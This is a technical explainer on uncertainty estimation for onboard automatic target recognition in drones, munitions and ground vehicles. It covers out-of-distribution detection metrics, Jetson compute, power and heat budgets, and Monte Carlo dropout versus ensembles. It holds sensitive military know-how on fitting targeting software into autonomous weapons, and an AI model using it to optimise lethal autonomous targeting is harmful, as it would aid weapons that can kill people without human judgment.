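# Uncertainty estimation on military edge hardware: what power, weight and compute limits cost in detecting unfamiliar targets

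## What an onboard recogniser does with a target it was not trained on

Automatic target recognition software finds objects such as vehicles and ships in sensor images and identifies their type. Drones, munitions and ground vehicles increasingly run it on a small onboard computer, because a radio link to a larger machine can be slow, jammed or missing. The recogniser is usually a neural network, a program that learns from labelled images, and these cover only the types its builders managed to collect. In the field it will also encounter unfamiliar targets, which are objects of types absent from the training data. Researchers use the more general term "out-of-distribution input".

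Uncertainty estimation gives each answer an uncertainty score, which should be higher for unfamiliar targets. The two best-known methods are Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random units switched off, and deep ensembles, which run several separately trained networks on the same image. Both multiply the computation needed. Small platforms have little computing power to spare, because their limits on the size, weight and power (SWaP) of the equipment they carry also apply to the computer. Other methods need less computation, but anyone choosing among them has to know how much worse they are at detecting unfamiliar targets.

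### From camera frame to class label

*Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022), a study from Johns Hopkins University and the US Army Research Laboratory, divides a recogniser into detection and classification. The detector takes a camera frame and marks the regions that may hold a target. Software crops each region and scales it to a fixed size, which was 224 by 224 pixels in the study's experiments. The classifier then makes one forward pass, a single run from input image to output. Its large part, the backbone, turns the crop into a list of numbers called features. Its small part, the head, turns the features into one raw number per class, called a logit.

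An onboard recogniser can miss an unfamiliar target at the first step, when the detector fails to mark it as an object. The classifier then has no region to label or score, so an uncertainty method attached to it cannot help. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindMeIfYouCan* that common tests of object detectors hide these cases.

If the detector does mark the object, the trouble moves to the head, which has a fixed list of classes and no entry for "none of these". A formula called softmax converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

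p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose a head is trained on three classes, the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and a truck, and produces logits of 6, 2 and 1 for a clear picture of a T-72. Softmax gives "T-72" about 98%. A tractor then produces logits of 1, −3 and −4, each five lower. The tractor matches all three classes worse than the tank did, yet the output is again "T-72" at 98%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) states that a traditional classifier has to put every test image into one of its trained classes. Safaei and colleagues add that it does so "with high confidence", though their own measurements, given below, partly qualify this claim.

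### Lack of knowledge and lack of detail

One kind of uncertainty in a recogniser, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from a lack of knowledge that more training data could reduce. *Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge* (Moore, 2023), a concept paper from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, gives the example of an enemy tank whose appearance has changed through new equipment or camouflage. The solution is to collect and label images of the tank as it now looks, then retrain the recogniser.

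Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the image itself, and more training data would not remove it. A vehicle three kilometres away behind smoke may be nothing more than a grey block on the sensor. It could be a T-72 or a BMP-2, and a million extra training pictures of both would not restore the missing detail. (Moore draws the boundary differently and keeps poor image quality out of the aleatoric category, so it is worth checking definitions before comparing papers.)

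The second kind can sharply reduce accuracy even when every target is familiar. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, reports tests of one classifier on vehicles cropped from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The labels were ordinary, such as military truck and armoured personnel carrier. Accuracy was 81% on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third, a spread the paper links to video quality. The classifier was a general-purpose image-and-text model with no further training on military vehicles, so a purpose-built recogniser might do better. Still, a score that rises whenever the picture is bad will produce many warnings about familiar vehicles.

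### Near and far

Unfamiliar inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the classes the recogniser was trained on. For a tank classifier, an unseen tank variant is a near input and a tractor is a far one.

MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of mostly Soviet-designed vehicles, provides good examples of unfamiliar targets that resemble trained ones. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) reports a test that used seven vehicle types for training and kept back three as unknowns. The seven included the T-62 tank and the BTR-60 personnel carrier. By elimination, the unknowns were the T-72, the BTR-70 and the BMP-2, so two of the three had a close relative in the training set. Another MSTAR study, *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), describes both the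 T-62 and the T-72 as "a tracked medium main battle tank", and its written descriptions of the two differ only in the name.

The boundary between near and far is not sharp. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark for this problem, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) sort their small-image tests into near and far by what the pictures show. They found that sorting ambiguous for ImageNet, a collection with a thousand varied classes, so they grouped its test sets by how difficult they were for existing methods. A military buyer faces the same problem. A bulldozer is a very different kind of vehicle from a tank, but it is also tracked, heavy and boxy, so it may be fairly near when seen from above or on radar.

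### Turning a score into a flag

Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the recogniser treats image x as unfamiliar if its score S(x) is at least a threshold λ, and otherwise accepts the classifier's label. The warning that an image is unfamiliar is called a flag. Each image then has one of four outcomes.

| | Score below threshold: label accepted | Score at or above threshold: flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar target** | Correct acceptance (the label may still be wrong) | False alarm |
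| **Unfamiliar target** | Missed flag | Correct flag |

Lowering the threshold turns missed flags into correct ones and, with the same movement, creates false alarms. Only a better score improves both.

A recogniser can raise a false alarm because the setting has changed, which does not always mean the method is broken. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes a civilian recogniser that gives no answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. It had been trained on minivans, but on footage from a new source the share of them it declined to name rose from 2.4% to 25%, while misnaming hardly increased. Giving no answer was arguably better than giving a wrong one, but it left a quarter of a known class unidentified. Zhang and colleagues argue that a good system should still recognise a familiar class under changed conditions,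 such as a dog in a blurred picture, and flag only new classes. Every method they tried had serious difficulty doing both.

### AUROC and FPR95 on ten images

Two measures recur throughout research on unfamiliar inputs, and ten invented images are enough to calculate both. Five show vehicles a classifier was trained on, the last half hidden by smoke, and five show vehicles it was not trained on.

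| Images | Uncertainty scores |
|---|---|
| Familiar: T-72s and BMP-2s | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 |
| Unfamiliar: two T-62s, a howitzer, two tractors | 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Five unfamiliar and five familiar images make 25 pairs. The T-62 at 0.25 outscores three familiar images, the T-62 at 0.40 and the howitzer outscore four each, and the two tractors outscore all five each. The unfamiliar image therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

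FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) uses the same definition. With only five familiar images, accepting 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold must be just above 0.60. Both T-62s and the howitzer score below that, so three of the five unfamiliar images are accepted as familiar and FPR95 is 60%.

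A system can have a respectable AUROC of 0.84 and still fail to flag most unfamiliar vehicles, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold and a fielded system uses only one. The failures here are mostly due to the smoky image. If the smoke cleared and the image's score fell to 0.35, AUROC would rise to 0.92 and FPR95 would drop to 20%.

At 30 frames a second, a network that accepts 95% of familiar frames will still wrongly flag a vehicle it was trained to recognise once or twice a second, unless the software combines frames before raising a flag.

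Papers differ on whether familiar or unfamiliar inputs are the positive class. The first version of *OpenOOD* (2022) counts familiar inputs as positive, while the 2023 version counts unfamiliar ones. AUROC stays the same if the direction of the score is reversed too, but FPR95 may change. If unfamiliar inputs are positive, FPR95 read literally is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. On the ten images above, that threshold is 0.25 and two familiar images are flagged, so FPR95 is 40% instead of 60%. A false positive is a missed flag in the formulas of *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022), but a false alarm under the opposite convention. Knowing which class is positive isn't always enough to interpret FPR95. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical benchmark, calls unfamiliar samples positive but sets its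 FPR95 threshold on 95% of the familiar data, so it is safest to check which group the 95% refers to.

These measures help test the claim that classifiers mislabel unfamiliar vehicles with high confidence. Safaei and colleagues trained on five of eight vehicle types, chosen at random, and treated the other three as unknown. Using softmax confidence as the score, they got an AUROC on visible-light images of about 0.96 at 1,000 metres and 0.90 at 3,000 metres. Unknown vehicles therefore tended to get lower confidence than known ones, though less reliably at long range. Some of the unknowns were probably easy to detect, because they were chosen at random from a list that ranged from a pickup truck to a T-72 tank.

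The result was far worse for ships. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, trained classifiers on radar images of cargo and fishing vessels and tested them on tankers. On one of their two datasets, the best of six models reached a softmax AUROC of only 0.425. Anything below 0.5 is worse than guessing, and here it means the models tended to assign higher confidence to the tankers than to the types of ship they were trained on. A different score, based on how far an image's features lie from the average features of each known class, reached 0.88 on the same tankers but only 0.48 on those in the other dataset. A buyer who knows only that a recogniser uses softmax confidence cannot tell whether it will give good warning of unfamiliar targets or be misleading.

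### What a flag can set in motion

A flag is only useful if something happens next. The system can hand the decision to an operator, look again, or decline to act.

US policy contains two of these responses. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, requires testing to show that a weapon can keep an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended. A system that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The passage does not mention unfamiliar targets, but a flag is one way for a system to register that it may be outside those limits. The wording may change. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reported in July that the White House had ordered the directive to be reviewed and updated within 90 days.

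Looking again works best against aleatoric uncertainty, because later frames carry more detail as smoke drifts and the range closes. It helps less with a tank variant missing from the training data, which will probably resemble the same trained class in frame after frame, although a new angle sometimes exposes the difference.

A platform with no radio link cannot consult an operator, which also weakens the other two responses. Nobody can overrule a false alarm, so each one may make the whole mission fail. That pushes designers towards a higher threshold, which leaves more unfamiliar targets unflagged. Whoever sets the threshold has to do it before launch, without seeing the scene. Retraining, Moore's remedy for epistemic uncertainty, also becomes harder, because it needs images from the field and a one-way munition without a transmitter returns none.

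Such platforms are already in use. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times reported in August that an onboard AI system had guided it. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) relays that report, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives more detail. Operators reportedly sent the drone towards the gas station, and software on an Nvidia Jetson Orin module then selected the final target. Ukrainian investigators inferred this because they found no antennas in the wreckage, the group of about six drones transmitted no radio signals, and the unencrypted module held terrain images and code showing which kinds of object the system had been trained to attack. The evidence comes from one side of the war, but it is fairly specific.

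DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), which also draws on the Times, reports that the drone failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and detonated near people sheltering there. The deaths are therefore not evidence of misrecognition. It is not publicly known whether the drone's software included any uncertainty check. Meduza reports that the module costs a few hundred dollars, and the investigators believe it handled both the terrain matching that kept the drone on course and the choice of target. On a drone built that way, an uncertainty check would have to share the same small computer.

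## Working out the power, weight, memory and time available on board

Adding an uncertainty check to a recogniser first requires working out how much of the onboard computer's capacity is free. The calculation starts with the time available for each answer, which depends on the camera's frame rate and the platform's speed. The choice of computer module then sets the memory and electrical power. The battery and cooling limit how long the module can draw that power, and the other programs on board use some of its capacity.

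### Milliseconds per frame

A camera running at f frames a second delivers a new frame every 1/f seconds, which at 30 frames a second is 33.3 ms. This is the frame budget. A moving platform has a second limit, because it keeps travelling while the computer works:

distance travelled = speed × delay

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) gives figures from a real flight. The Swedish company tested a drone in winter at Karlskoga, in fog and at −18 °C. The drone looked for three types of vehicle: a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. All its software ran on board, on a Jetson Orin Nano, one of NVIDIA's smallest computer modules. The recogniser was YOLOv8 Nano, a small network that marks and classifies objects in the same forward pass, without a separate classifier.

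Scaleout aimed to process each frame in 30 ms or less on a drone flying at about 20 m/s and capturing 30 frames a second. It reports that the drone sustained about 30 ms per frame. The drone moved about 0.6 m before each result was ready, and about 3 ms remained before the next frame.

The time a second pass would add depends on what the 30 ms includes, which Scaleout does not break down. Some of that time may be spent fetching the image, scaling it and merging overlapping boxes, none of which a second pass would need to repeat. The network probably takes well under 30 ms. On the same module, NVIDIA measured a much larger network, the image classifier ViT-Base, at 98 images a second, or about 10 ms each. But if the steps run one after another, a second pass longer than 3 ms would overrun the frame. An evaluator should ask how long each step takes and whether the software prepares one image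 while the network works on another, in which case the processor may be busy for less than the full 30 ms.

An uncertainty check does not have to run on every frame, because a vehicle's type stays the same between frames even though tracking needs a new position each time. Ten frames with 3.3 ms to spare in each provide 33 ms, enough for one extra 30 ms pass every third of a second. The drone travels about 7 m in that time. This works only if the software can split the extra pass into short pieces or run it at low priority, and a vehicle visible for less than a third of a second may never get a score.

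### What the module supplies

The Jetson family are the most widely fielded chips for onboard AI, in China and Russia as well as the West, according to *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 paper from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Each Jetson module combines ordinary processor cores, a graphics processor (GPU) that runs the neural networks, and memory that the two share.

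The figures below come from the maker, NVIDIA. Those for the Orin Nano and Orin NX are from their separate data sheets (NVIDIA, 2026; NVIDIA, 2026), those for the AGX Orin are from NVIDIA's comparison of the Orin range, and those for Thor are from its *Jetson Modules*. The Orin Nano 2, which NVIDIA (2026) announced in August for the first half of 2027, is not yet on sale. Its power range is from Electronic Design's *Mini SOM Brings LLMs to Robots and Drones*.

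| Module | Power settings | Memory | Highest rating, trillion operations a second | Module mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano 4GB | 7–25 W | 4 GB | 34 | 28 g |
| Orin Nano 8GB | 7–25 W | 8 GB | 67 | 28 g |
| Orin Nano 2 | 15–40 W | 8 GB | 78 | – |
| Orin NX 16GB | 10–40 W | 16 GB | 157 | 28 g |
| AGX Orin 64GB | 15–60 W | 64 GB | 275 | – |
| Thor (T5000) | 40–130 W | 128 GB | 2,070 (4-bit numbers) | – |

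The masses are for bare modules, which cannot work alone. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *General questions about Jetson nano orin 8gb and Jetson Nano super* gives 174 g for the Orin Nano developer kit, which adds a cooler and a circuit board with connectors. A user in *Jetson Orin DevKit weight* reports 887 g for the AGX Orin kit. A drone builder can use a lighter board than the kit's, but the assembled computer will always weigh more than the module's 28 g.

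Memory is rarely the obstacle for a small recogniser. Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv8, puts Scaleout's model at around 10.7 MB, so hundreds of copies would fit in 8 GB. CSET's *Onboard AI Constraints and Limitations* stresses that the computer also needs room for the intermediate results of each pass. Even with those, the operating system, images and maps in memory, several networks of this size would still fit.

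A model that handles both images and text, with 8 billion weights stored at 4 bits each, fills 4 GB, so two copies would take up all the memory of an Orin Nano. Such a model is also slow, because the chip must read every weight from memory for each fragment of text it produces. At the module's top memory speed of 102 GB a second, reading 4 GB takes 39 ms, compared with about 0.1 ms for the 10.7 MB detector. The 39 ms read limits output to about 25 fragments a second. NVIDIA measured 19 for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model of that size.

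### Why rated operations overstate delivered speed

A buyer could find at least five speed ratings for the 16 GB Orin NX. NVIDIA's data sheet lists 157, 100, 78 and 50 trillion operations a second. Unmanned Systems Technology describes the STRIKE O, a computer for drones and defence that contains a 16 GB Orin NX and delivers up to 60 trillion.

The 157 rating is higher than the 78 because it assumes a sparse network, in which two of every four weights are zero and the GPU can skip multiplying by them. An ordinary trained network does not have this pattern unless its builders remove weights and retrain it, so the lower, "dense" figure is the one to use. The 100 and 50 are the sparse and dense ratings without the fastest power setting, which draws up to 40 W.

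The 60 appears to be the GPU's share alone, because NVIDIA attributes 40 trillion of the 100 trillion operations to two separate accelerators on the same chip, which software has to send work to explicitly. At the fastest setting, they account for 80 of the 157, leaving 77 for the GPU. The 8 GB Orin Nano's GPU is rated at 67 on the same basis. A recogniser that uses only the GPU would gain about 15% from moving to an Orin NX, although the total rating more than doubles. The clock speeds of the two GPUs, 1,173 and 1,020 MHz, differ by the same 15%.

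All these ratings are also for 8-bit whole numbers. Many networks run on 16-bit numbers, for which NVIDIA rates the Orin Nano at 17 trillion operations a second instead of 33. NVIDIA's 2,070 rating for Thor is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, so dividing it by the Orin Nano's 67 doesn't show how much faster Thor is.

Real networks do not reach even the rating for the number format they use. At the Orin Nano's fastest setting, NVIDIA measured ViT-Base at 158 images a second with 16-bit numbers. The network applies about 86 million weights to each of 197 image patches, with one multiplication and one addition per weight, or roughly 35 billion operations per image. So the module delivered about 5.5 trillion useful operations a second, a third of the 16-bit rating and 8% of the advertised 67 trillion. The GPU spends the rest of the time moving data and running steps that leave parts of it idle.

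Comparisons between generations have the same problem. NVIDIA rated the Orin NX at five times the speed of its predecessor, the Xavier NX, but measured an average gain of only 2.1 times on five of its own networks, and hoped that better software would raise this to about 3.1. Ratings can also understate the gain. The Orin Nano 2 is rated only 16% above the current module, yet NVIDIA claims it is twice as fast, thanks partly to faster memory. NVIDIA did not state in the announcement whether the rating of 78 trillion operations per second assumes sparsity. Only the time measured for the actual network on the actual module, at the power setting it will use in flight, is worth putting in a budget.

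### What a watt costs in battery

Suppose an uncertainty check makes the module draw P extra watts for t hours. If the battery stores E watt-hours per kilogram and the platform can use a fraction u of that, after losses and a reserve, the extra battery mass is:

m = P × t / (E × u)

If a lithium battery stores 200 Wh/kg and 75% of that is usable, each extra watt adds 3.3 g of battery for a half-hour flight. Moving an Orin Nano from its 7 W setting to its 25 W setting adds 18 W, which requires another 60 g of battery, about twice the mass of the module. Both battery figures are assumptions and should be replaced with the real battery's values.

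A drone that hovers on rotors pays more, because it also has to lift the added battery. If each extra kilogram takes k watts to carry, the formula becomes:

m = P × t / (E × u − k × t)

If k is 150 W/kg, also an assumed value, the battery mass needed doubles to 6.7 g per watt, or 120 g for the 18 W load. The second term grows with flight time and cancels the first at one hour, so all the added battery's energy goes into lifting its own weight. A winged drone has a much smaller k and avoids most of this extra mass.

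A designer may prefer to keep the same battery and accept a shorter flight. KFUPM's *TEAM M024*, a student project at a Saudi university, used an Orin Nano with a 14.8 V, 10,000 mAh battery, which holds 148 Wh. If a drone of this kind empties that battery in half an hour with its computer at 7 W, it draws about 296 W in total. Raising the computer to 25 W would shorten the flight by a little under two minutes. The rotors use nearly all the energy, so the battery does not rule out extra computing on short flights.

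ViT-Base ran at 98 images a second on the original Orin Nano, with a 15 W limit, and at 158 with the newer 25 W setting. If the module drew its full power limit both times, each image took about 0.15 to 0.16 joules, so the faster setting used almost no extra energy per image. Energy use rises with the number of passes at either setting.

### Heat

Nearly all the electricity that enters the module leaves it as heat, and the cooler has to carry that heat away. Once temperatures settle, the chip's temperature is roughly:

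chip temperature = air temperature + R × power

R is the cooler's thermal resistance, the number of degrees the chip warms above the surrounding air for each watt. The Orin NX slows down when its chip reaches 99 °C, so a cooler just good enough for 15 W in air at 40 °C has an R of (99 − 40) / 15, or about 3.9 °C per watt. With the same cooler at 25 W, the chip would run about 98 °C hotter than the air, so the module could sustain that setting only in air at about 0 °C or below. At −18 °C, the cooler could handle almost 30 W.

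Scaleout's winter flight was thus an easy test for cooling, and the same drone might not process each frame in 30 ms in a desert. If heat forced the module down to two thirds of its speed, the 30 ms would become 45 ms and every frame would be late. The flight was a harder test of the module's tolerance for cold, because NVIDIA lists −25 °C as the lower limit for the Orin Nano but its data sheet reports a day of continuous running only at −5 °C.

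A cooler can outweigh the computer. Connect Tech's *NVIDIA® Jetson Orin™ NX Thermal Transfer Plate* describes a 33 g metal plate for the 28 g Orin NX, and the plate only transfers heat to a chassis or another cooler. For the older Jetson Nano, a reply to thais15 in *Minimum weight of Nano Board (without IO board and heatsink)* gives 15 g for the module and 46 g for the heat sink with its screws and spring.

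A cold module takes some minutes to warm up, so a short bench test can miss the slowdown. A timing test should last at least as long as the mission and use the real enclosure in the hottest air the buyer expects.

### What the other software takes

Recognition was one of five functions on Scaleout's drone. The others estimated each detected vehicle's position, ranked the vehicles, steered towards the last known position of any vehicle that had disappeared, and followed it once it reappeared. The steering loop ran about 30 to 50 times a second. The drone also kept a database of detections and shared it with a ground station and other drones whenever it had a radio link.

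Much of this is light arithmetic that can run on the CPU, but the Orin Nano has only six CPU cores. It also lacks a dedicated video encoder, so a drone that sends video home has to compress it on those cores. NVIDIA estimates that one high-definition stream at 30 frames a second occupies one or two of them, which is up to a third of the CPU. The Orin Nano has no separate accelerators for neural networks either, so a second network for navigation or uncertainty has to share GPU time with the detector.

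The time left for an uncertainty check is therefore:

spare time = frame budget − preparation − forward pass − other work on the same processor

Each term should be close to its slowest value, not its average. If one frame in a hundred took 36 ms instead of 30, the average would hardly change, but the drone would miss a deadline about every three seconds.

Scaleout describes no separate check for unfamiliar vehicles. The software uses the detector's own confidence to decide how much each sighting counts towards the estimated position, so doubtful sightings count for less but are not discarded. Scaleout acknowledges that new target types will make the model worse over time. Its solution is to retrain between missions and send out an updated model, which helps later flights but not the one that first meets the new vehicle.

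### A small drone, a one-way weapon and a ground vehicle

A small drone like Scaleout's reaches its limits on time and heat before it runs out of memory or battery energy. The same computer may also be used on larger aircraft. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian firms that sell recognition as a compact module (a chip with its software and sometimes a camera) for anything from small piloted drones to long-range strike drones. A developer that sells one module for every platform has to fit the uncertainty check within the limits of the smallest platform.

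Energy is a minor concern for a loitering munition or missile, since by the first formula above an extra watt adds about 1 g of battery on a ten-minute flight. Price and space matter more, because each weapon flies only once and needs its own computer, which has to fit into a narrow body. NVIDIA charges $249 for an Orin Nano developer kit, which suggests that a second computer just for uncertainty would add a few hundred dollars per weapon.

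Such modules have been reported in Russian weapons besides the Zaporizhzhia drone. *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* (Shilov, 2026) covers a Ukrainian report of a Jetson in the S-71 Monochrome missile. In 2025 TechSpot relayed a post by the Ukrainian major general Vladyslav Klochkov, who wrote that the MS001 drone carries a Jetson Orin and can find and strike targets without outside commands. Both reports come from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. A Jetson in the wreckage shows that a weapon had room for this class of computer, but it doesn't show what software the computer ran.

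A munition may wait in a depot for longer than the five-year storage life NVIDIA gives its Orin modules, which assumes a controlled environment at 18 to 30 °C. NVIDIA also states that it does not design or warrant its products for military use. Buyers who want evidence that the computer will still work after storage and launch, and still run any uncertainty check on time, have to produce it themselves.

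A ground vehicle has an engine to generate power and can carry a heavier computer. UST Media reports on one example from a 2023 defence exhibition, Systel's Kite-Strike II, which packages an AGX Orin to meet military standards for the environment, electrical interference and vehicle power. Dust and water favour a sealed case, which makes cooling harder. *Seeing the Unseen*, from the manufacturer Sealevel, describes a sealed AGX Orin computer with no fan, so all the heat has to leave through the case. At 60 W, keeping the chip below 99 °C in air at 50 °C requires an R of about 0.8. The R of the drone cooler above is nearly five times as high.

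The larger computer may also have more images to process. An AGX Orin accepts up to six cameras directly, and at 30 frames a second each, six cameras produce 180 images a second, or one every 5.6 ms. The module's 275 trillion operations a second then allow about 1.5 trillion per image. By the same generous rating, an Orin Nano with one camera has 2.2 trillion per image. A vehicle that watches every direction at once may therefore have less computing power per image than a small drone, unless its software runs the uncertainty check only on objects the detector has already marked.

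### Whether newer chips will make room

GovAI's paper is about general-purpose AI models, which are far larger than a vehicle detector, but it describes the same trade-off. More capable models need chips that are heavier, more expensive and use more power. GovAI therefore expects militaries to put the most sophisticated autonomy first on a few large, costly platforms or on computers elsewhere, while small mass-produced drones use simpler systems. The paper estimates that most drones will be able to carry models as capable as today's best in one to three years, if current trends hold. That forecast covers only whether a model fits on board, and GovAI finds that large general-purpose models are still too slow for many fast drone tasks. When choosing a chip, it recommends prioritizing efficiency within the platform's limits over peak performance, and notes that several competitors claim to beat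 the Jetsons on efficiency or price.

The Orin Nano 2 should help sooner. NVIDIA states that its 15 W setting matches the current module's performance with 40% less power, which would ease the heat problem. If it also halved Scaleout's 30 ms, which would require speeding up every step and not just the network, each frame would have 18 ms free. That is enough for one more 15 ms pass, but not for the five or ten that a large ensemble needs. A developer could instead use the gain for a bigger detector that recognises vehicles at longer range. If that detector doubled the running time, the spare time would fall back to 3 ms.

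## What repeated passes and ensembles cost on embedded hardware

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles both make several predictions for one image and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the target is unfamiliar. Researchers usually use these two methods as benchmarks for ones that need less computation. A small drone with 3 ms free in each frame cannot run either at its full frame rate. The time they need beyond those 3 ms depends mainly on how much of the network each prediction repeats and how much of the processor's capacity a single pass already uses.

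### Several answers from one network

Ordinary training produces one set of weights, although many other sets would fit the training images about as well. A fully Bayesian recogniser would average the predictions of all of them, giving more influence to the sets that fit best. Mielke, in a thesis on the YOLOv8 detector, calls this impractical or even infeasible for large models and real-time detection. Repeated passes and ensembles therefore approximate it with a handful of sets.

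Dropout began as a training technique. Each layer of a network is made up of units, and each unit outputs a number. During training, the software sets each unit's output to zero with a fixed probability, say 20%, choosing at random again for every image. It multiplies the remaining outputs by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so that the layer's total stays the same on average. The network then cannot depend heavily on any one unit, which makes it less likely to memorise its training images. Software normally turns dropout off after training, so the same image always gets the same answer.

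In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on. To judge a crop of a vehicle, the recogniser then works as follows:

1. It switches off a random selection of units and makes a forward pass.
2. It repeats this with a fresh selection each time, until it has M predictions.
3. It averages the M sets of class probabilities to get its answer.
4. It measures how much the predictions differ to get its uncertainty score.

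Each pass in effect uses a different, slightly smaller network. Training moved all these networks towards the right answers on the training images but did not constrain them to give matching answers on anything else, so their outputs tend to vary more for an unfamiliar target. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, warns that this method only crudely approximates the Bayesian average and often understates epistemic uncertainty.

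Klein also writes that a developer can add the method to a finished network just by switching dropout on. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) had to do more for two finished object detectors, YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx. In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, they inserted dropout into the detectors and trained the altered layers for another 20 epochs (runs through the training images). With much less extra training, the detectors tolerated drop rates of only about 1%.

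### Several networks

Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell proposed deep ensembles in 2017. The developer trains M networks on the same images, starting each from different random weights and usually shuffling the images differently. The trained networks have different weights, so they can give different answers where the training images did not determine one. The onboard computer runs all M networks on the same crop and averages their class probabilities.

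Klein describes deep ensembles as the best-performing approach in practice for large networks, although nothing guarantees that the members will differ in useful ways. Ensembles also have an advantage in acceptance testing, because a fixed set of networks gives the same image the same score each time. With dropout, an image near the threshold may be flagged in one run but not the next, unless the software uses the same random numbers each time.

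### Turning disagreement into a number

Suppose prediction m gives class k the probability p_m(k). The averaged prediction is:

p̄(k) = [p_1(k) + p_2(k) + … + p_M(k)] / M

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share:

H(p) = −[p(1) log₂ p(1) + p(2) log₂ p(2) + … + p(K) log₂ p(K)]

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction, H(p̄). It rises both when each member is unsure and when the members are sure of different things. Mutual information separates the two by subtracting the members' own average entropy:

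I = H(p̄) − [H(p_1) + H(p_2) + … + H(p_M)] / M

The subtracted part is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, since it reflects uncertainty common to all the members. The remainder measures disagreement between members and is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

In the invented example below, three ensemble members classify a T-72 half hidden by smoke and then a tractor. All three were trained on T-72s, BMP-2s and trucks.

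| | T-72 | BMP-2 | Truck | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smoky T-72** | | | | |
| Member 1 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 1.205 |
| Member 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.295 |
| Member 3 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 1.369 |
| Average prediction | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.295 |
| **Tractor** | | | | |
| Member 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.569 |
| Member 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.922 |
| Member 3 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1.054 |
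| Average prediction | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.295 |

The averaged predictions are identical for the two vehicles, so neither average confidence nor predictive entropy can distinguish them. The members' own entropies average 1.290 bits for the T-72 and 0.848 for the tractor, which leaves mutual information of 0.005 and 0.447 bits respectively. Member 1 alone would have been more confident about the tractor (90%) than about the real tank (65%).

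The choice of formula therefore matters, and it costs almost nothing, because a few logarithms are trivial next to a forward pass. Müller and colleagues ran up to 20 passes per image and then used predictive entropy as their score, which would give this tank and this tractor the same number. (YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx give each class a separate yes-or-no probability, so for them the study computed an entropy per class and took the mean. Mutual information can be computed class by class in the same way.)

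Mutual information fails to flag an unfamiliar target when the members agree on a wrong answer. If all three give an unseen T-62 a 95% chance of being a T-72, mutual information is close to zero. This is a particular danger with unfamiliar targets that resemble known ones, because the members learned from the same images and may make the same mistakes.

More predictions make the score steadier, but with diminishing returns. The random error in an average of independent passes shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many passes. Klein found that about ten ensemble members were enough for stable results on a small test problem. Müller and colleagues found that varying the number of passes between 5 and 20 had only a minor effect, although eight of the nine best settings they list used 20.

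### What M predictions cost

If one forward pass takes time t and energy e, and the network's weights occupy w megabytes, the basic costs are:

| | One network | Monte Carlo dropout, M passes | Deep ensemble, M members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per image, one pass after another | t | M × t | M × t |
| Energy per image | e | M × e | M × e |
| Stored weights | w | w | M × w |
| Full training runs | 1 | 1 | M |

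The GPU normally computes the switched-off units anyway and multiplies the results by zero, so switching off 20% of the units does not cut the computation in a pass by 20%. Monte Carlo stochastic depth, the method that Müller and colleagues propose, drops whole blocks of layers instead of single units, but their published algorithm also computes each block before discarding it. Even software that skipped the dropped blocks would save little. At a drop rate of 20%, the highest among their best settings, 20 passes would still require at least as much computation as 16 full ones.

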